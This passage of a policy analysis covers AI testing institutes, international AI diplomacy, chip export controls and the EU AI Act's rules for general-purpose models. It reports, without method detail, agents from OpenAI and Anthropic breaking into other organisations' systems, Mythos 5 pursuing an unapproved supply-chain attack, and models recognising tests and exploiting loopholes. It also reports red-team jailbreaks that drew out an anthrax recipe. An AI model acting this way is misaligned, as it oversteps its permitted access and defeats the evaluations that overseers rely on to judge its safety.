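The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new wording came from an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.

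The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A director appointed in April 2026 left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others think the White House connection could bring it more attention and money.

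Even so, the centre has a great deal of access to companies' models. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits it with rigorous work despite precarious funding. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, the executive branch can rename, redirect or shrink the centre largely as it likes.

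### What happens in an evaluation

An evaluation starts when a developer agrees to share a model, but outsiders often can't tell which developers have agreed. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of Parliament asked which companies had given the British institute early access, and the minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary".

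Accounts also differ on how much the testers can see. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. Knowing how a model was trained matters most when testing for loss of control, because a model might behave well throughout a test for reasons that only someone with that knowledge could spot.

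The testers want to know what a model can do and how hard it is to get past its safeguards. They learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every dangerous request, so developers frequently give the American centre versions with weaker safeguards or none. The British institute has a red team that tests safeguards by acting as an attacker would. A reporter watched the team get a recipe for weaponised anthrax from a chatbot that had at first refused to help. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

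The institute then tells the developer what it found. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, said companies try to fix the problem and report back. Government agencies may also see the results. In the United States, experts from several agencies can take part in the tests, and some of the work is classified.

The British institute publishes some of its findings and shares others only with certain companies and agencies. Some of this secrecy is justified because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company fixed the fault. The American centre now publishes even less, but in October 2026 it helped write voluntary guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre also worked with the company Scale AI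 on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous.

After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model. It can release a model that did badly or decline to submit one for testing.

### The cyber tests of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the company feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

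One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 in May. These results show that a model can complete the whole simulated attack, but on their own they are weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five by chance. The simulation also can't show how a model would do against a real company whose staff are watching for intruders.

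Anthropic had a commercial interest in people believing that its model was extraordinarily powerful, so it mattered that the institute, which had nothing to sell, tested Mythos too. Ministers acted on the institute's findings the week after Anthropic's announcement, when they published the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. They told firms that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before. They also passed on the institute's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

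The institute has since looked more closely at models that act without permission. It reported on unsanctioned actions by AI agents in August, and in October it published an investigation of one of its own incidents, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unapproved supply-chain attack.

### Who controls access

Governments can also intervene in voluntary testing, although its critics usually worry that companies will withdraw. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, according to Politico reporting relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. The United States argued that it should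 secure its own systems before foreign partners saw the models.

Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

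Access improved within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He said of the arrangement, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so the best-funded testing institute in the world depends on the goodwill of a few American companies and the American government.

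Other countries with similar institutes, including Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore, have even less to bargain with. Britain has coordinated an international network of these institutes since December 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya, and works on the science of testing. Britain and Australia also agreed in May 2026 to share findings and allow for staff exchanges. Such cooperation spreads knowledge and may spare companies the patchwork of competing national tests that CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* warns about. But it does not guarantee any institute access to models. The White House asked for Mythos 5.1 and other new models to be held back from Britain even though the United States belonged to the network.

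### Did the findings change anything?

There is reasonable evidence that testing has improved safeguards. Davies's account of companies fixing faults is one example, though he works for the institute and did not say what they fixed. NIST credits its agreements with "voluntary product improvements" but doesn't list any. OpenAI gave more detail in September 2025, when it said that the American centre had found a way for an attacker to take control of ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaws within one business day of being told.

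The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger change. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But developers run tests like these under their own frameworks, so the institutes can claim at most part of the credit.

None of these accounts describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because of what an institute found. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but it had already decided to do so when the British results came out. The institutes seem to be good at getting companies to make repairs that are much less disruptive than a delay. Nobody has yet seen what a company would do if an institute found a fault that the company could not fix before a planned launch.

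The institutes' effect on governments is easier to see. In late November 2026, the British institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the letter also warned that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would work on much more powerful systems, and that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. Burnham repeated the main warning to Parliament, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and made control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. In 2014, when *Superintelligence* was published, no government had a testing institute that could give such advice.

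The institutes are also limited in what they can find out. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. This is a milder form of the problem Bostrom called the treacherous turn, and more money or legal power would not solve it without better testing methods. The British institute is studying whether models notice tests and change their behaviour.

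### The case for legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and that Britain needed new statutory powers. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). They listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models and the lack of any power to stop unsafe development.

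The MPs wanted to keep the institute separate from the new regulator they proposed. Under their plan, described in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator could pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. A company may be more open with scientists who cannot punish it, but knowing that their evidence could reach the regulator would probably reduce this benefit.

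Defenders of the present arrangement can point to the early access to models it has provided. Narayan said in August 2026 that only Britain and the United States saw frontier models before release, and called this "really, really unique" in ITPro's *Reports* on possible regulation. He was willing to consider compulsory testing if it became necessary, but his plans in October went little further. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

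Britain could help with some of this by passing a law that bars companies from selling a model there until the institute has tested it. Such a law would have done much less about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Only the United States could readily compel a test of a model like that, and its testing body has a much smaller budget than the British institute and no permanent director.

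## International summits, United Nations bodies and US–China talks

Since 2023 governments have discussed advanced AI risk at four summits, in two new United Nations bodies and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing, but they have not yet agreed on a binding limit on what anyone may build. An agreement between governments could settle which institutes may test which models. It could also hold back every leading developer at once, so that none falls behind by being careful.

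### Four summits

The British government hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because the models did not do what people intended. They made modest promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies at home and meet again. On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed with the leading companies that governments should take part in testing models before release. The British institute still depends on such voluntary arrangements.

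The day before the second summit opened in Seoul in May 2024, 25 leading scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and the late Daniel Kahneman, argued in the journal *Science* that governments had made too little progress since Bletchley. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, they thought AI that outperforms people across many critical domains could arrive within that decade or the next, and that governments were doing far too little to prepare for that possibility. They wanted risk assessments to be compulsory and developers to have to demonstrate that their systems were safe, as aircraft makers do. They also proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches a given capability and relax if progress slows. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems and to halt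 it.

The 25 wrote together because they agreed, so they were not a representative sample of the field. But one of their complaints, about funding, is easy to check. They pointed out that the American testing institute had $10 million a year, while the US Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. The comparison is rough, because the FDA oversees a vast range of products already on sale. Still, the institute's budget was no bigger in 2026.

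Ministers in Seoul moved some way towards what the scientists wanted. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a statement that described the danger more exactly than the Bletchley Declaration had, including models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The signatories promised to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to develop proposals in time for the next summit. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies also made promises at the summit, and these have produced more lasting results, since a dozen safety frameworks now exist.

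The governments' thresholds did not appear at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They commended the earlier summits' work on safety and called for AI to be safe and trustworthy, but did not mention catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

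Close to 90 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Most of its themes concern spreading the benefits of AI through access to computing power, training, science and economic growth. On security, the signatories pointed to voluntary measures led by industry. Companies at the summit promised to share data on how people use their products and to test their models in more languages, but neither promise has much to do with loss of control. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

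The meetings also dropped the word "safety" from their name, going from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. One obvious reason is the change of government in Washington in January 2025. Another is that the later hosts brought in many more countries. Most of these have no frontier developer of their own, and many worry more about being shut out of the technology than about losing control of it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, technology minister of India, which hosted the Delhi summit, wrote in a foreword to the scientific report by Bengio and colleagues that fair access to computing power and data was essential, and that global frameworks for managing the risks "are still immature". About three times as many governments and organisations signed at Delhi as at Bletchley, but they agreed to much less about catastrophic risk.

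### The International AI Safety Report

The most durable product of the Bletchley summit is probably the International AI Safety Report, which the attending governments commissioned. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Subject specialists comment on early drafts. The full draft then goes to senior academic advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and a panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations. The British AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute, provide the secretariat. The writers consider all the comments but have full discretion over the text.

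Governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report line by line, but no government can strike a sentence from the report by Bengio's team. This lets the team work faster. However, a government commits itself to nothing by nominating a reviewer, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

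The 2026 edition lists panel nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not on the list. American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft did review the draft, and many of the writers and advisers work at American institutions.

Bengio and colleagues found that companies had expanded their safety commitments but that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. They also narrowed the report's scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Meanwhile, the summits that received the report were moving away from the gravest risks to other subjects.

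The International AI Safety Report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, although Bengio, Hinton and Yao, who all work on it, signed the 2024 call for licensing and compulsory assessments. Hinton and Yao serve as senior advisers. Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to accept the same account of the science, but it also means a minister can welcome the report without responding to any proposal.

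A yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field. The 2026 edition, published in February, recorded that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By April, Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes finish the British institute's simulated network attack, which would take a person much longer. The tasks differ, but an official who relied on the February figure would have been poorly prepared.

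### The United Nations panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe any, and it excluded military uses from the panel's remit. When the Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

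The panel presents its findings to the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet once a year. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. The Assembly required the Geneva meeting to produce a summary by its two chairs. Neither body can make rules, inspect a developer or penalise anyone.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva conference that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines live together, Axios reported. Stuart Russell gave a similar warning there. Every UN member can take part, including countries that had no voice at Bletchley or Seoul but would bear some of the risk. Bostrom and his colleagues gave the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who would share that risk. But the country with the most capable developers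 opposed the panel's appointment, and such a forum has little influence over a government that doesn't want to listen.

### China's rules on AI

In some respects, China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does, though mostly for different reasons. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services such as chatbots to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Earlier rules cover recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

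Chinese officials can, in principle, keep a product off the market until it passes, a power that the British and American testing institutes lack. They use it mainly to control content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing subversive, discriminatory or false material, but approval does not depend on a test of whether a model could escape human control. The measures also exempt companies and laboratories that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. An AI system could therefore become dangerous inside a laboratory before these rules applied to it.

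Chinese officials write about the risks that worried Bostrom. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but leaves the details for later. Chinese developers received failing grades for existential safety from the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that these measures have had little effect on them so far. A more recent proposal deals more directly with dangerous capabilities. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Beijing wants export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

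### American controls on chips

The United States has used far more legal force to keep advanced chips from China than to support any international safety measure. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most advanced of these chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to Chinese companies' operations in third countries.

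Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best chips instead rented access to them from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips then rose across South-East Asia. The Biden administration tried to close such gaps in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

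In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US government loosened its chip export controls further by agreeing to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China wanted to build its own.

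In November 2026 the administration changed direction again. Its new rule, which took effect on the 19th, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China. The threshold given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier model needs. Chips that a foreign data centre already owns can fall under the rule if the centre starts renting them to a Chinese customer. The administration also began requiring licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and on 23 November it blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies.

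The rule may be vulnerable in court. The Commerce Department's export bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this history and notes that the announcement, unusually, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The law firm reads this as a sign of disagreement between departments.

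The rule followed a political scandal, not a new finding about the danger of AI. The scandal concerned Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company that investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule could still have a large effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from foreign rentals by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Anews reports that the new restrictions have already slowed work on some Chinese models. Alibaba is now training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

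It is harder to judge whether the controls make a catastrophe less likely. In Bostrom's race model, a wide gap between the leader and its rivals reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety, so the controls could give American developers more time to be careful, though they don't require developers to use the time that way. Bessent has presented the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is a reason to extend the lead rather than slow down. The controls also push China to build a chip industry that would be beyond American control, and they give Beijing a grievance to raise in any safety talks.

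### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi agreed on new AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials supported the talks because they expected to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

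The first round took place in September, alongside trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI. The American name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, therefore does not mean that the two governments have taken up Bostrom's subject in particular.

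OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' websites in 2026, which shows why an incident channel between the US and China would be useful. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if American agents got into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington would need a fast and believable way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But the published texts do not define an incident. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a Straits Times article that recounts LaRoche's argument, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would operate the channel on each side.

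Negotiators knew about these gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by Chinese state television, cited a person involved on the Chinese side on what the November round should settle. The list includes a shared scale for grading risks, and rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. Bessent's public list was shorter and less demanding. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command. The problem extends beyond these two governments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found few countries with stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents even at home.

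Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The agreement would be easy to deny later because it was only spoken and one side described it in a television interview, and it does not cover civilian systems.

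It is unclear whether the promised exchange between officials took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had described it as part of the Shenzhen meeting. Yet five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still noted that the next dialogue was due in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed the 27th. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen fell within the deadline, so on a generous reading they kept the promise to talk. But that conversation is not enough for the incident channel, which will be useless in a crisis unless the two governments have settled beforehand how it works.

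The chip dispute has not ended the talks so far. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the new rule broke an understanding between the two presidents, but it also extended a pause on its own export curbs on critical minerals. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of creating a "technological iron curtain".

### Whether declarations and reports have replaced treaties

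One defence of the past three years is that governments need shared definitions and shared science before they can make binding commitments. Yuyuan Tantian wrote of the US–China talks that if the two sides disagree on what a major risk is, they cannot coordinate on anything that follows. Environmental diplomacy offers some support for this view. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol limited the production of harmful chemicals only two years later. The climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992.

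AI diplomacy has differed from the ozone negotiations, in which each agreement was firmer than the one before. Governments acknowledged possible catastrophe from AI in 2023, promised thresholds in 2024 and had dropped both by 2025, although the scientists they had commissioned were reporting more evidence of danger each year. More research might not have changed that, and governments did not always wait for research before acting. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in May 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that September. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it leaves each state wide discretion over how to apply it to private companies, which helps to explain why governments could agree on it so soon.

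Critics sometimes suggest that governments have used reports and summits as a substitute for treaties. This fits the ministers who signed in Seoul, who got credit for promising thresholds and faced no consequences when none appeared. It fits the American government less well, because that government has been open about its opposition. It voted against the UN panel, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Without the summits and reports, there would almost certainly still be no treaty, and governments would know less about what one should contain.

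The chip controls are the strongest evidence that uncertainty was not the main obstacle. American officials wrote 132 pages of binding rules on computing power without waiting for an international panel to agree, because they were trying to restrain a rival. A treaty is harder, since it would have to restrain American developers too and each side would need to check that the other was complying. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Such a treaty would need a record of who uses large amounts of computing power and where. The new rule creates one, but for now only the American side is collecting it, and only to find Chinese customers.

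## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer the most capable AI models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine a company that fails to meet them or take its model off the EU market, powers that the British and American testing institutes lack.

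### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and left most others alone. That works for a program with one purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose, since one customer may use it to write advertisements and another to screen applicants. Under the draft, the main duties would have fallen on whoever turned the model into a high-risk product, although only the model's developer knew how it worked and could change it.

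The member states proposed covering general-purpose systems in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of large models the following June. France, Germany and Italy resisted such duties in November 2023, arguing that codes of conduct would be enough. France hoped that Mistral, a young French company, would compete with American companies, and Germany hoped the same of Aleph Alpha. The compromise of December 2023 places light duties on the developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act entered into force in August 2024.

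The systemic risks include some that Bostrom wrote about. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber-attacks, large-scale manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. A developer selling in Europe therefore has a legal duty to address loss of control.

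### Which models count

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would take about a month to perform that many.

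A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission may consider, for example, how many people use the model and how far it can act without human help.

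### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
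- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyber-attack.

Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these extra duties, as the news site Arab48 notes.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them another way.

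Stelling and colleagues point out that the safety and security chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a safety framework that meets specified criteria. They must also give it a report on each new model that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code requires them to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, and some other serious harms within 15 days.

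Under the Code, safety frameworks that were voluntary become evidence that a regulator can demand. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but because it signed the Code, it must give the AI Office one for any model with systemic risk. The company still chooses its own risk thresholds, however, and most frameworks have been vague about these.

According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

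### Powers and fines

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that it planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel in the meantime. But the panel first met only shortly before that year ended. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also do not have to comply until August 2027.

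Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. A regulation in force since 10 August governs how providers must grant access and how the Commission appoints outside experts to help. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the regulation in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

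A €600 million fine equals about eleven days of that company's revenue. If delaying a model would cost it more, paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying the law. The threat to its European sales is more serious. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission says it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety,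 transparency measures*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20 others. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered how companies secure their models and monitor their use, and whether outsiders evaluate the models. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, including how much time it needs.

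In October the Commission took up incidents from the summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked for more. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions included how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

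The Commission may next open formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that it planned to do so against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Thomas Regnier, another spokesman, argued in October that the rules were already working because they had made companies give regulators information, but he declined to say what the Commission had learned. No company is known to have withdrawn or delayed a model because of these requests.

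### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the summer's incidents, since the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might also treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

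The official's reading would let the Commission punish a company after a break-in that reached Europe. It would do much less about the danger Bostrom described, that the first serious escape may be irreversible. The Code is stronger on this point because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development, and both companies signed it. But the Code cannot widen the Act's legal scope. If the Commission fines either company, a court will probably have to decide how far that scope extends.

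### What the Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package known as the AI Omnibus. The package delayed parts of the Act, mainly the high-risk rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for those rules.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
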